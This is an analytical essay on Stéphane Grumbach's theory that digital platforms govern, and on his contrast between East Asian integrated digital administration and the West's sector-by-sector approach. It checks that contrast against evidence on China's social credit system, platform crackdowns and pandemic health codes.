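# Stéphane Grumbach on how China and the West govern through digital platforms

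## Who is Stéphane Grumbach, and why does he say platforms govern?

Stéphane Grumbach is a French computer scientist and a research director at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology. He spent the first part of his career on databases and now writes about digital platforms, which are services such as search engines, social networks and ride-hailing apps. Platforms connect people, firms or things by processing data about them, and usually produce none of what the parties exchange. His central claim is that platform companies have taken on part of the work of governing, because they hold information about populations that states lack and use it to steer what people do. *Digital control and the global ecosystem* adds that East Asian governments build digital systems into public administration as parts of one design, while Western countries handle digital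 questions sector by sector. This contrast is hard to understand without his theory of platforms, which he developed between about 2014 and 2017, mostly with Western examples.

### From query languages to Beijing

In *Between Formal Systems and Belief Systems*, a December 2025 interview with Roberto Zicari, Grumbach recalls taking master's degrees in mathematics and Chinese at the same time. The rules forbade this, and he managed it only because the university's computer system was still under development. He had started Chinese in high school, and he chose science over diplomacy because it offered more intellectual freedom. At Inria he worked on query languages, which are formal languages for asking a database questions. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Stéphane Grumbach*, lists papers from 1991 and 1995 with Victor Vianu on "tractable" query languages, which are restricted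 enough that a computer can answer any query in a reasonable time.

Inria's president later asked him to run the institute's international relations. That post led to one as science counsellor at the French embassy in Beijing, and then to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he headed LIAMA, a joint laboratory for computer science, automation and applied mathematics. LIAMA began as a Sino-French venture, and Grumbach (2009) announced in *Sino-French IT Lab in Beijing Opens to European Institutions* that it was opening to the rest of Europe. He spent eight years in China altogether.

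Grumbach tells Zicari that he started to think seriously about how technology affects societies while he was a diplomat, though he did not yet connect this with his database work. Years of arranging scientific cooperation between countries then led him to ask how platforms would change relations between nations, and in particular how they would shift "asymmetries of information, coordination, and power". An information asymmetry exists when one party knows far more than another and gains power from it. He adds that he never shared the belief, common among Western scientists 25 years ago, that all nations would converge on one political model.

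People often make their careers sound more orderly in retrospect, but some of Grumbach's work from the time supports his account. In 2013 he gave a conference paper on big data with China as "the next Global Challenger" in its title. In a 2014 article for the magazine ERCIM News, he used the ten most visited websites in each country to estimate which countries harvest whose data. By his estimate, the United States collected most of the data generated in most countries, including European ones. Europe had no large platform of its own. Visits to popular sites are a rough proxy for data flows, but the article shows that he was looking for an asymmetry between countries that trade statistics don't capture.

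Back in France, he joined IXXI, the complex systems institute in Lyon, in 2014 and later directed it. He also belongs to GEODE, a research group on the geopolitics of data. His GEODE profile, *Stéphane Grumbach*, lists information asymmetries and "control society" among his topics. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze popularized the second term in 1990. It means a society that guides conduct more by continuous monitoring and feedback than by confinement (in prisons, barracks or factories) or direct command. In 2022 Grumbach published *L'empire des algorithmes*, a book on the geopolitics of control that ties the digital revolution to the environmental crisis.

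### How a platform comes to know a city

Grumbach (2017), in *Digital Platforms*, starts from intermediation, which is the matching of people with each other or with the goods, services and information they need. It is much older than computers, and banks, shops, libraries and travel agencies all do it. Matching is essentially information processing, because whoever knows most about both sides can make the best match. The firms that process information best were therefore always likely to take it over.

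Unlike older companies, those firms separated matching from the rest of the business. Uber finds passengers but doesn't manage cars, as a taxi company does. In *Qu’est-ce que l’intermédiation algorithmique ?*, Grumbach (2015) treats this separation as the core of the disruption, because a company that only exchanges information can operate in a city where it has no other presence. It can also come between an older firm and its customers, which he calls disintermediation. A search engine does this to a weather site when it shows the forecast above the links.

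Such a company builds its first service from data that other people produced. A search engine copies web pages, and a social network stores what its members upload. People who use the service leave traces of what they typed, what they clicked and where they were. Any rival can copy the same web pages, but it usually can't get the traces. The company grows by using them to build further services, such as personalised results, targeted advertising or statistics on what a whole country is searching for, and these produce more traces.

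Platforms also benefit from network effects, which make a service more valuable to each person as more people join. Grumbach describes two loops. In the first, more users generate more data, which improves the platform's matches and attracts more users. In the second, more users attract outside firms that want to sell or build things on the platform, and their offerings attract more users. Grumbach uses the second loop to explain the fall of Nokia and BlackBerry. He thinks Apple and Android phones beat them because outside developers could keep extending what the phones did, not because the phones had better technology.

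To describe the strength of this effect, Grumbach's 2015 article relies on Metcalfe's law, by which the power of a network grows with the square of its number of users. A group of *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 users make 45 possible links and 20 users make 190. In his account, venture capital adds to the effect. Investors spread money over many start-ups, expect to recover it from a handful, and therefore push those few to wipe out their competitors. This is how he explains why one platform dominates in almost every sector and the others trail far behind.

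But the square law overstates the value of some platforms, because it counts every possible link as equally valuable. A passenger in Lyon gains almost nothing from another thousand drivers in Boston. Ride-hailing is a set of local networks, and a driver can run two apps on one phone. A search engine or a phone operating system fits the pattern Grumbach describes much better. The difference matters because his theory takes so many of its examples from Uber.

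For two centuries, states knew more about their populations than anybody else. They ran ever more detailed censuses, and statisticians turned the answers into norms, such as a normal life expectancy or unemployment rate, that governments could aim for. Grumbach argues that states are losing this lead. Android and iOS phones provide more location sensors for predicting traffic than any administration can gather. Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, can produce economic statistics for China in real time, while public statistics are slow and expensive to produce. Platforms therefore tend to gather more information about what people do in a territory than its authorities have, without needing an office there.

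This is convincing for things that change by the hour, such as traffic, prices and attention. It is less so for incomes, land ownership or causes of death, which tax offices and registries record and a ride-hailing firm does not. Grumbach himself acknowledged in 2015 that the two kinds of data still differed in nature. Fast data can also be inaccurate. In 2014 he cited Google Flu, which estimated influenza from people's searches, as running ahead of the American health authorities. Two years later, *Platforms as Governments*, which he wrote with his Inria colleague Aurélien Faravelon, called it somewhat inaccurate and noted that it had closed. The paper also admits that nobody measures the movement of data as agencies measure the movement of goods and capital. The claim that the state's share of knowledge keeps shrinking may well be true, but it rests on well-chosen examples rather than measurement.

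### Entry from below

A carmaker that wants to sell abroad must first deal with customs, safety standards and tax law. If it dislikes the terms, it negotiates with the government. Grumbach calls this entering a territory from the top. He argues that platforms enter from the bottom. People download the app, and by the time the authorities object, the company can point to a population that has already chosen it. He made this argument in 2015, when he spoke of a kind of plebiscite, and events in London in 2017 seemed to prove him right.

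That September the city's transport authority, Transport for London, refused to renew Uber's licence because it judged the company not "fit and proper" to hold one. Uber claimed that 3.5 million people had used its app at least once in the previous three months, and 850,000 signed a petition against the decision. Grumbach sees the episode as showing how politically risky opposing a platform becomes once people have adopted it.

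Uber kept operating while it appealed. In June 2018 a magistrates' court granted it a 15-month licence with conditions, after the company conceded that the original refusal was justified and changed how it was run. Transport for London refused again in 2019, and a court again overruled it in 2020. In 2022 the authority itself issued Uber a licence for two and a half years.

Uber stayed in London, as Grumbach's theory would predict, but it did so by satisfying a court and a regulator, and there is no sign that the petition decided the outcome. London is also an unusual example of entry from below, because Uber had obtained a licence there in 2012, like any other minicab firm. UberPop in France is a clearer example, because it let people without a professional licence drive passengers in their own cars. In 2015 Grumbach expected a French ban on UberPop to leave the platform stronger, as he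 thought earlier bans had done. Uber suspended UberPop that July and never brought it back, but continued to operate in France with licensed drivers.

Other cases support his argument better. Airbnb helped to defeat a San Francisco ballot proposal on short-term rentals in November 2015, which was a literal plebiscite. Yet his 2017 paper also mentions Seoul, which blocked Uber's arrival and so allowed a local competitor to emerge. Popularity makes a platform harder to refuse, most of all where the authority has waited longest, but the authority can still set terms. Grumbach seems to accept this when he advises cities to spend less effort on bans and more on developing local rivals.

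### Governments as platforms, platforms as governments

Faravelon and Grumbach presented *Platforms as Governments* at an Oxford conference in September 2016. The title reverses "government as a platform", a slogan of the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who meant that a state should put its services online and open its data so that citizens can build on both. Faravelon and Grumbach think this is happening. They cite the open data charter that the G8 countries signed in 2013, which makes public data open by default unless security, privacy or intellectual property prevents it. They also cite France, which developed its own version of Facebook's Safety Check, the tool people used to report that they were safe during the Paris attacks of November 2015. But they concede that no government has yet produced anything with the impact of a search engine or a social network. Governments also differ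 from platforms in opening their data, since platforms open their services but keep the data.

They also make the bolder claim that platforms govern. They define governing, after Michel Foucault, as the ability to influence and control people's behaviour towards a certain goal. By that definition Waze, the navigation app, governs. It collects drivers' positions, computes a way round a traffic jam and sends cars down a street that used to be quiet, without consulting the residents or ordering drivers to go that way. They point out that nothing would stop such a company from charging a neighbourhood to keep traffic away, or a shopping district to attract it.

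This technique is called algorithmic regulation. It steers behaviour by continuously collecting data and responding to it with computed rules, such as scores, rankings or automatic sanctions. The Quebec magazine Relations (2022) gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software sets workers' targets and issues rewards and penalties. Uber's ratings are another example. In 2015 Grumbach welcomed them as trust built from below, since passengers now vouch for a driver as an employer once did. But Uber still decides how low a driver's rating can fall before the driver loses the job.

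The definition is arguably too broad, since it also covers a supermarket that puts sweets beside the till to influence what customers buy, and nobody calls that a government. Faravelon and Grumbach grant that platforms have little or no responsibility for a territory and do not explicitly rely on coercion. But unlike the supermarket, platforms constantly watch and adjust, and they can be hard to leave. Uber can reasonably be said to govern drivers who live on its fares, because they cannot ignore it the way a motorist can ignore Waze.

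A company can also influence millions of people without controlling them well enough to get the outcome it wants, or the one the public needs. Paul Gowder's book *The Networked Leviathan* starts from the failure of Facebook, Google and Amazon to govern their own users. One result was that counterfeit masks were sold during a pandemic.

The "right to be forgotten" is the authors' best example of a platform governing, but it also counts against their claim. In May 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that people may ask Google to drop certain pages about them from its results. Google has to judge each request first because, as Grumbach observed in 2015, European administrations lack the means to do it. A private company thus administers a European right. But a court imposed that duty over Google's opposition, so the state seems to be forcing the platform to work for it rather than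 being displaced by it.

Faravelon and Grumbach end with scenarios, which they offer as aids to thought, not forecasts. In one, the conflict of 2016 continues. In another, states and platforms keep separate domains and strike agreements. For example, a government might gain the right to extract aggregate statistics about its territory from a platform's data, or a platform might help collect taxes. In the most radical scenario, states and platforms merge. Platforms may take over public tasks such as transport, online voting and identity management across borders. Or governments may become platforms within their own borders, take control of the data that concerns them, and ban or absorb private competitors.

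## How does he compare China with the West?

Between 2013 and 2017, Grumbach mainly asked which countries had large platforms of their own. The United States and China had them and Europe did not, so he contrasted Europe with the other two. From 2018 he asked how governments use digital systems, and he now grouped the United States with Europe as "Western countries", and Japan with China. Evidence for the first contrast doesn't support the second, because a country can have the world's biggest platforms, as the United States does, without an overall plan for governing with them.

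### A resource like crude oil

The 2013 conference paper *The stakes of Big Data in the IT industry* starts from the fact that a handful of corporations, almost all American, run the web's most popular services. Grumbach thinks it matters a great deal which country a search engine comes from, because whoever runs the service harvests the data, and data have become "a resource much like iron ore or crude oil". Europe had few alternatives to the American services. He found Asia livelier, with strong systems in Japan and a Korean market that relied equally on Korean, Chinese and American ones. But the "real alternative" came from China, whose industry already ranked second in the world and might one day challenge the American lead.

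The comparison of data to oil describes Europe's position quite well, since Europe gives away a raw material and buys back the finished product. But it is misleading about what China had gained. Oil can be burned only once, while anyone with a copy of some data can use it again, so a stock of data is worth less than a service that people use every day and that keeps producing more data.

A year later, Grumbach (2014) drew the contrast more sharply in *La Chine au cœur de la société de l'information*. He notes that the leading sites (Google, Facebook, YouTube, Yahoo!, Wikipedia, Twitter and Amazon) were all American, and writes that everywhere except China, Europe included, people had got used to this dependence. Russia was arguably another exception, since the search engine Yandex and the social network VK led there. By 2017 he was naming Russia, Japan and Korea among the countries where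 platforms are concentrated.

Censorship explains part of the Chinese exception. The government blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Google moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010, so Chinese companies grew up without their strongest foreign rivals. This is hard to reconcile with Grumbach's claim in the 2017 paper that nobody has imposed geographic frontiers on cyberspace and that nobody can expect it in future, since China had by then imposed them on most of the sites on his 2014 list.

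### Bargaining with platforms

At a public conference in Lyon in March 2016, Grumbach said that Europe cannot negotiate with American platforms because, unlike Japan or Korea, it has nothing to replace them with, according to a summary by the metropolitan area's citizens' council (Conseil de développement du Grand Lyon, *Big data*, 2016). A government that threatens to shut out a search engine needs another one for people to use.

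When an audience member asked why Europe had no large digital companies, Grumbach gave mostly political reasons. He said that data mean power, and that Europe does not think of itself as a power and kept 28 separate defence policies. It had no common project for the future and was certain only that tomorrow would be harder than today. He added that regulation held companies back and that Europeans outside the United Kingdom did not know how to use their personal data. He was also impatient with official enthusiasm for innovation, saying that companies innovate without being urged to if they know where they are going, and that urging the others changes nothing.

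In 2017 Grumbach added an economic reason. European start-ups can't find the venture capital they need to grow very fast, so they either fail or sell to an American company. He also accused various territories of fighting "backward battles" to protect established firms and rules such as the right to be forgotten. In Lyon he had already explained one of his objections to that right, which is that Google learns from each request which page a person wants hidden, and so knows more about them.

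His picture of Europe is somewhat exaggerated. He wrote in 2017 that no major platform had come from the continent, but Spotify was Swedish and Booking.com had started in Amsterdam (though an American group had bought it in 2005). He was right about search, social networks and phone operating systems, which matter most to his theory because so many other services depend on them. Health, education and energy still had no dominant platform, and he warned that if Europeans failed to take control of intermediation in those sectors, they would lose both the income and a say in the new norms.

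Grumbach contrasts Europe's record with two Asian examples, the first of which concerns public data. Western governments had promised to open their data by default, but he doubts that this helps the local economy if large foreign platforms are best able to exploit it. Chinese authorities instead organise competitions for access, so a company that wants a city's traffic records, for example, has to win them from the body that holds them. He thinks this leaves the authorities in control of the economic value of public data and of how public bodies and companies divide the work of managing a city.

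He describes the practice in only two sentences and names no city, competition or winner, so the example shows that such a policy is possible but not how common it is or whether it works. An authority that chooses who sees its data can favour well-connected firms and withhold embarrassing figures from journalists, which open data is partly meant to prevent.

The other example is Seoul's decision to block Uber, which he credits with making room for a local rival. Uber suspended its service with unlicensed drivers there in March 2015, and Kakao launched a taxi app the same month. But Kakao already ran the messaging app that nearly every Korean with a smartphone used. A European city that banned Uber would have had no such company to replace it, which is perhaps why Grumbach sees little benefit in bans by themselves. By his own theory, a dominant Korean app will eventually gather as much information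 about Seoul as Uber would have, but the city gains a company within reach of Korean regulators. He makes the same case for Europe, writing that regulating platforms "flying the European flag" would be a very different matter.

### Sector by sector, or as a whole

Grumbach introduces his comparison of governments in the 2018 paper *Digital Control and the Earth Ecosystem*. He begins with two opposing changes, both caused by technology. People are rapidly gaining mastery of information, which lets control reach everything "from society to biology", but they are losing their dominance over the environment. He observes that Western countries "seem to mainly address these issues in each activity sector independently", while "various holistic models" are emerging in East Asia, where technologies serve coherent political objectives.

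Europe illustrates what he means by sectors, with one authority enforcing data protection, another licensing Uber, and a carbon market pricing emissions from power stations. Each can do its job without the others, and nobody has to decide what purpose all the data should serve together, whereas a government with an overall design would start by deciding that.

In a later version for a Japanese volume, *Digital control and the global ecosystem*, Grumbach reworded the contrast, changing "holistic models" to "global models". He is French, and *global* in French usually means "overall", so he is probably still describing how complete the design is, not an ambition to spread it round the world. He also brings in the state directly, writing that digital systems in East Asia now join with public administration to provide "bio-political services" in support of a vision that includes nature, humans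 and machines. Biopolitics is Foucault's word for government that looks after and manages a population's health, births and lifespan. Examples include a vaccination register and a phone app used to decide who may board a train during an epidemic.

In both abstracts, Grumbach contrasts how governments in China and the West connect their systems. He does not mention social credit (the records, blacklists and penalties that many Western readers think of first when they hear of digital government in China), and his contrast could hold even if China had never used it.

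All Grumbach writes about Japan is that the paper considers some aspects of its cyber-strategy alongside China's. He probably means Society 5.0, a programme that the Japanese government adopted in 2016 to merge digital and physical space in answer to problems such as ageing. The programme's vision closely fits his description, but Japan's administration fits it much less well. He used the present tense for what was, at least in Japan, still a plan. Japan did not open its Digital Agency until September 2021, and the agency spent until 2024 removing rules that required people to submit documents on floppy disks.

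Japan holds competitive elections and has independent courts, so if it belongs in the same group as China, an overall digital design doesn't by itself make a government authoritarian. The grouping also hides differences between the two countries, including what citizens can do when the system gets something wrong.

The West has not always worked by sector either. In Lyon in 2016, Grumbach called the state as platform an interesting answer to private platforms and possibly the future of public administration. According to the Conseil de développement du Grand Lyon, he credited California and the United Kingdom with promoting it. Britain had by then moved its ministries' websites onto a single site, GOV.UK. The words "seem" and "mainly" in his 2018 sentence are therefore important, because they limit the contrast to a difference of degree, which is easier to defend than two opposite ways of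 governing.

### The argument from planetary limits

Grumbach's interest in East Asia depends on an argument about the environment. The argument is spread across the 2017 paper and the texts on East Asia, and he commits to some parts of it much more firmly than others.

1. *Environmental limits require coordination across sectors.* He asserts this. Grumbach wrote in 2017 that many means of acting on ecosystems require people to abolish barriers between "seemingly independent sectors".
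2. *Coordination requires information and control.* He asserts that societies will adapt to the planet's limits "with and through digital platforms". Whether mastery of information can win back the control that climate change is taking away is something he asks, in both versions of the East Asian paper, and does not answer.
3. *East Asian governments are integrating their digital systems, and Western ones mostly are not.* He asserts this too, with the hedges already mentioned.
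4. *Integrated states are therefore better placed to govern the Anthropocene.* He only asks this. The title of *Digital Control and the Earth Ecosystem* continues with the question of whether East Asia will design that governance, and in the later version "will" has become "can".
5. *The danger is digital authoritarian rule.* He reports "a rising fear" of it, without saying whose fear it is or how far he shares it.

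Electricity shows why the first two claims are plausible. A great many wind turbines and rooftop solar panels produce power irregularly. Somebody has to match this supply, minute by minute, with millions of consumers and with electric cars that could charge at noon or at midnight. An energy ministry that knows nothing about transport would do this badly. In 2017 Grumbach asked what could manage such a market better than a platform.

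The step from there to East Asia is weaker. An integrated system gives a government the means to cut emissions, but it would work equally well for raising steel output or finding dissidents. Much therefore depends on the objectives, which he calls coherent without saying that they are green. Coordination between countries is a separate problem. In 2017 he wrote that states had shown little ability to agree on common objectives and were not really designed for it. A government that has integrated all its own ministries still has to reach agreement with other governments, and he gives no reason to think that integration at home makes this easier.

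The hope of balancing production and consumption in real time also gives rise to the fear of authoritarian rule, because someone must know what people produce and consume as it happens. Grumbach moves directly from the "rising fear" to the East Asian models with the words "Interestingly though". He seems to offer those models as a possible way around the danger, though a reader could equally take them as examples of it.

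He also suspected a deeper link between the two transformations. *Digital Revolution or Anthropocenic Feedback?*, which he wrote with the biologist Olivier Hamant, investigates whether scarcity has helped digital technology to spread. In biology, scarce resources favour "horizontal" strategies of resilience, such as sexual reproduction, in which organisms exchange genes instead of copying themselves. Platforms likewise let people deal directly with each other and flatten hierarchies, so perhaps societies adopted them because resources were running short. Grumbach and Hamant raise this as a hypothesis, and cheap processors and mobile phones explain much of this growth more simply. The hypothesis also fits awkwardly with the East Asian paper, because if scarcity favours horizontal exchange, one would not expect the best answer to come from governments that design everything together.

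### "Perhaps promising"

By November 2020 Grumbach was asserting what he had earlier only suspected. In the outline of a lecture for a French network of Asia scholars, GIS Asie's *L'Asie à l'ère de l'anthropocène* (2020), he wrote that it is no accident that the digital revolution and the Anthropocene coincide. He argued that people know how serious the threats are but plan as if they did not, and that this is a greater difficulty than their inability to foresee the future. In his view, digital technology brings a control society capable of mastering its own limits. He wrote that East Asia holds a "singular and perhaps promising" position at a time when everything has to be rethought, and that the Chinese and Japanese governments are developing a digital vision that serves new balances with ecosystems.

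This is his warmest passage about China, and even it ends with "a world of utopias and dystopias". He also gives a cultural reason, that East Asians see nature, culture and technology as parts of one whole, which he illustrates with "kamis" and robots. Kami are the spirits of Shinto, a Japanese religion, so they are weak evidence about China. Culture is also a poor guide to what governments do. Imperial China cleared most of its forests although its Taoist poets celebrated nature, and modern Japan has lined many of its rivers with concrete.

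In *L'empire des algorithmes* (May 2022), Grumbach treats the digital revolution and the environmental upheaval as parts of the "great acceleration", the steep rise since the 1950s in almost all human activity and its effects on the planet. According to the publisher's summary, digital systems allow real-time control of a growing share of human, environmental, biological and technological actors, and public authorities have to find a new position among the resulting forces. The summary says the book analyses how this changes relations between nations, but does not mention China or any other country.

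By 2023 he was more critical of platforms everywhere. In 2016 he and Faravelon had conceded that platforms do not explicitly rely on coercion, but the abstract for a 2023 seminar at Politecnico di Milano, *The emergence of control society at the time of planetary boundaries*, describes them as having "an unparalleled coercive force". He now argued that whoever controls flows of data eventually controls flows of matter, energy, knowledge and living beings, including people. In his view, states were having to find a new balance with the platforms, and the balance among countries increasingly depended on how far each controlled digital power. This comparison returns to the question of 2013, since it ranks countries by how much digital power they hold rather than by how they govern with it.

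In the December 2025 interview *Between Formal Systems and Belief Systems*, Grumbach calls the old Western belief in political convergence "deeply naïve". He had long worried that nation-states would be structurally unable to manage the environment together, and that disorder, conflict and even a world war could follow. He says recent events do little to contradict this. He also compares a political system's beliefs to the axioms of a formal language, which limit what anyone can express in it. In his view, two countries at war each hold a truth that the other cannot accept.

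As a remedy, Grumbach proposes that governments move away from "rigid, imperative" commands and towards shaping feedback loops, adapting continually to shocks instead of trying to predict them. For example, if the price of electricity rises as the grid comes under strain, many factories will find it cheaper to wait, though nobody has ordered them to stop. Grumbach does not present any East Asian government as the model for this approach. Strict plans and quotas, which Chinese officials have long used, look more like what he wants to leave behind. But the subtler control he proposes is also the kind that marks a control society, and people may find a price or a ranking harder to contest than a command, because no official has visibly given an order.

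Grumbach rejects convergence, but he does not describe a clash of governance models in any of these texts. The closest he comes is the "US/China competition" that GEODE lists among his research topics, and his 2013 mention of a possible challenge by Chinese industry to American dominance. The biography that accompanies the 2025 interview refers to "contrasting visions" of governance in North America, East Asia and Europe. It again separates America from Europe, and it leaves open whether these visions conflict, borrow from each other or simply coexist.

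## Does China's record match his account?

In his texts on East Asia, Grumbach doesn't distinguish between a government wanting its digital systems to work as one, passing laws to that end, and actually integrating them. A test of his account has to look at each, because a government can do the first two and still run hundreds of separate databases. Although Grumbach left the social credit system out of his comparison, it is a good place to start because it is China's longest and best-documented attempt to make agencies act on each other's records.

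### Lists, grades and points

The founding document is the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. It complained of food scandals, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic fraud, and blamed weak incentives to keep one's word. The State Council wanted basic credit laws, shared records covering the whole of society, and working rewards and punishments in place by 2020. The plan applies to officials and courts as well as companies and citizens. Civil servants, for example, were to have "sincerity dossiers" that would count towards promotion. The plan is an overall design in Grumbach's sense, but it does not propose to give every citizen a numerical score.

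In *Le système de crédit social en Chine* (2021), the French researcher Séverine Arsène traced how social credit developed in China. She read national regulations issued since 2014 and articles on Credit China, the government website where anyone can check whether a person or company is on a national blacklist. She found a "kaleidoscope" of systems.

The harshest is the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of people and companies that ignore a judgment, typically by not paying a debt or a fine. Under a 2016 agreement with 43 other departments, a listing triggers up to 32 kinds of measure, so a debtor may be unable to buy a plane ticket or apply for certain public jobs. Each regulator also keeps records on the companies it deals with. The tax administration grades taxpayers from A to D and watches the bottom two grades more closely, and other agencies keep their own blacklists.

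Chinese cities run points schemes for their residents. In Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, each resident starts with 800 points. Residents gain points by giving blood, volunteering or being recognised as a "green" household, and lose them for traffic offences, unpaid wages or abuse of the official complaints procedure. Those with more than 900 points get benefits such as cheaper loans, while those with fewer than 700 face higher interest rates and, if they work for the state, cannot be promoted. Scores between 700 and 900 have little effect.

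Sesame Credit is a commercial score from Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. It draws on payment history, spending habits, assets, personal details and social connections, with social connections counting for 5% of the score. A good score can let the user rent a shared bicycle without a deposit. There is no official penalty for a bad score.

Nobody has merged these into one score, partly because the agencies share little data. According to Arsène, each passes on its verdict (a grade or a listing) but not the file behind it. Rocca (2020), in *Crédit social*, adds that many agencies don't want to exchange data because information gives them power. Local people have resisted too. Suining, a county in Jiangsu, dropped a scheme after residents refused to let officials sort them into classes A to D. (Rocca places the scheme in a larger city in Sichuan with the same romanised name, and instead blames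 absurd criteria and false information.) The central bank first encouraged private companies to develop credit scores but then gave the national licence to a new company, Baihang. By 2022, *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German China research institute MERICS, described a system whose main purpose had become enforcing existing laws, with no unified score planned.

### What the system does to people and firms

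The term "algorithmic regulation" fits Sesame Credit much better than the court's blacklist. Arsène compares the blacklists to criminal records and penalty points on a driving licence, with public shaming added. She suspects the private scores shape small everyday choices more widely, whereas the public system affects a narrow group severely. Her sources show what the government says it is doing, and she found little evidence on whether any of it changes behaviour.

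Jean-Louis Rocca, a sociologist at Sciences Po in Paris, wrote to just under 40 Chinese acquaintances to ask whether they knew their own social credit score or those of family and friends, and how the system affected their lives. None knew of any score, and several said his questions had prompted their first conversation about it. Rocca does not claim this was a scientific survey, and his contacts were students, professors and lawyers, who are unlikely to be on a debtors' list. But the result fits a 2017 online survey, cited by Arsène, in which few people knew about the public system.

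Haemin Jee's Stanford dissertation, *Credit for compliance* (2022), has the strongest evidence of effects. It combines an original survey, interviews with policy makers and data from local blacklists. Jee found that the main targets are firms, which the authorities list for breaking existing tax, labour, intellectual property and environmental laws. She then compared changes in law enforcement in pilot cities with those in similar cities outside the pilot (difference-in-differences). Enforcement was better in the pilot cities, and political oversight was no greater. This method accounts for lasting differences between cities, but not for other changes that coincided with the pilot, such as a new mayor who joined it and reformed the inspectorate in the same year.

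According to Jee, Chinese agencies share information poorly, and local officials collude with the businesses they supervise. Stronger courts might fix this, but they might also constrain the Party, so the leadership adds new records and penalties on top of the old institutions. If Jee is right, China pursues integration because its sectors are so fragmented, which matters for Grumbach's contrast between China and the West.

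That doesn't make the records politically neutral. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied the first company scores made public, which came from Zhejiang province. According to *China's Corporate Social Credit System and Its Implications*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, politically connected firms scored higher overall, but better-governed and more profitable firms did not. The connected firms scored higher mainly because they collected merits for approved donations, volunteering and government awards.

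### The rules up to 2026

In March 2025, eleven years after the first social credit plan, China's leadership was still asking for unified rules. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published 23 measures for a system covering "all types of entities" under such rules, the government website gov.cn reported. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer, in *The Future of a Smart Society with Chinese Marxist-Leninist Characteristics* (2025), calls this the first significant high-level general statement on social credit since 2014.

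Most of what followed concerns companies. Under "credit repair" measures in force since April 2026, a firm can apply to have a negative record removed, after which the official platforms may no longer use or share it, as the law firm CMS's *Corporate reputation in China* explains. In March 2026 the State Council's general office released an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). The plan calls for unified rules for official evaluations of companies and links them to market ratings, partly so that small firms can borrow more easily, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). A national social credit law has been in preparation for years, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026.

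Provinces have legislated in the meantime. Fujian's 53-article regulation took effect on 16 September 2026. The provincial newspaper's report, 福建日报's *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026), also describes how one city's score is now used. In Xiamen, 999,000 residents have signed up to use their "egret points" to see a doctor first and pay later at 67 public hospitals. The city says this has saved them over 14 million minutes, which is about 14 minutes per person.

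### Who commands the platforms?

Grumbach's account also depends on companies serving the state's design. The best evidence on this comes from Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo's book *Governing Digital China* (2025). In its opening chapter, *The Digital Dilemma*, they argue that outsiders give the Chinese state too much credit. Officials want a growing digital economy and a stable regime, but they can't build services that people like, so they hire companies such as Tencent and Alibaba as advisers and contractors. For example, procurement notices name Tencent and Sina as the only qualified bidders for some work on managing online opinion.

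The companies in turn depend on data that users produce. Most users prefer more privacy and less censorship, and they post less or go elsewhere if a platform ignores this. A company that sees this happening has a commercial reason to resist the state, and the authors say Alibaba and Tencent did resist requests to pool their credit data centrally. The authors call the arrangement "popular corporatism".

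Their main evidence on users is a face-to-face survey from the summer of 2018. Interviewers reached 3,144 people, a response rate of 67.1%. They chose places at random by GPS coordinates, so the sample included migrant workers who are missing from household lists. The survey left out Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Macao, and a separate survey covered Beijing. The authors compare it with a similar survey of 3,989 people in 2008. About 12% of internet users got round the national firewall to look for political information. People who found online discussion more open and diverse also trusted the central government more, though people who trust the government may notice less censorship.

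Approval of social credit in such surveys also depends on what people have heard. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* summarises an experiment in which telling students at elite universities about the system's repressive potential lowered their support by 12%. Better surveys are unlikely soon. Stockmann says in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), that this kind of fieldwork is no longer possible in China.

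The survey also predates the state's campaign against the same companies. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share offering in history, Ant's, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just publicly criticised them. Ant had to restructure, and in 2021 its consumer loan service, Huabei, began reporting borrowers to the central bank's credit database. Companies had thus lost part of the dispute over data, although these reports covered loans and repayments, not purchases.

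Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 against the wishes of the internet regulator. Within a week, the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York exchange, paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan (1.2 billion dollars) in 2022 and got its app back in the stores in January 2023. Didi's several hundred million users gave it no visible protection of the kind Grumbach saw in Uber's London petition.

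Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use algorithms to get users addicted or to charge them unfairly different prices. They must also promote "mainstream values", and the more influential services must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The state is claiming authority over the technique that Grumbach says platforms use to govern. But the companies write these filings themselves, and officials who could not have built the systems will struggle to check them.

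Stockmann and Luo can explain all this because they say the state can coerce companies but often chooses not to. That makes their theory hard to refute, since it can attribute a concession to companies' leverage and a crackdown to the top-down mode. The cases suggest that the state decides who may own a platform, where it may list and which data it must hand over. Companies still influence how services work from day to day, within limits that the state can change in a week.

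### Health codes

The pandemic health codes come closest to Grumbach's account. Hangzhou introduced one in February 2020 with Alibaba's help, and other places soon copied it. Residents entered identity and health details in Alipay or WeChat, which nearly everyone already had. The system combined these with official data on infections, travel and, later, test results, and displayed a colour. Green let the holder move about, while yellow or red usually meant quarantine. Yu and Creemers note in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China* that local governments ran the codes and set the criteria, while technology companies built and operated much of the system.

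In *Rule by Algorithm*, the law professor Miao argues that such a code combines a rule and its enforcement in a single automated act. Nobody issued an order that a citizen could challenge in court, and the person whose code turned red could not see why. She also sees social credit as an algorithm that serves as law. Her view seems right for the codes but overstated for social credit, since Yu and Creemers find that officials still collect and enter data by traditional methods for some of its functions.

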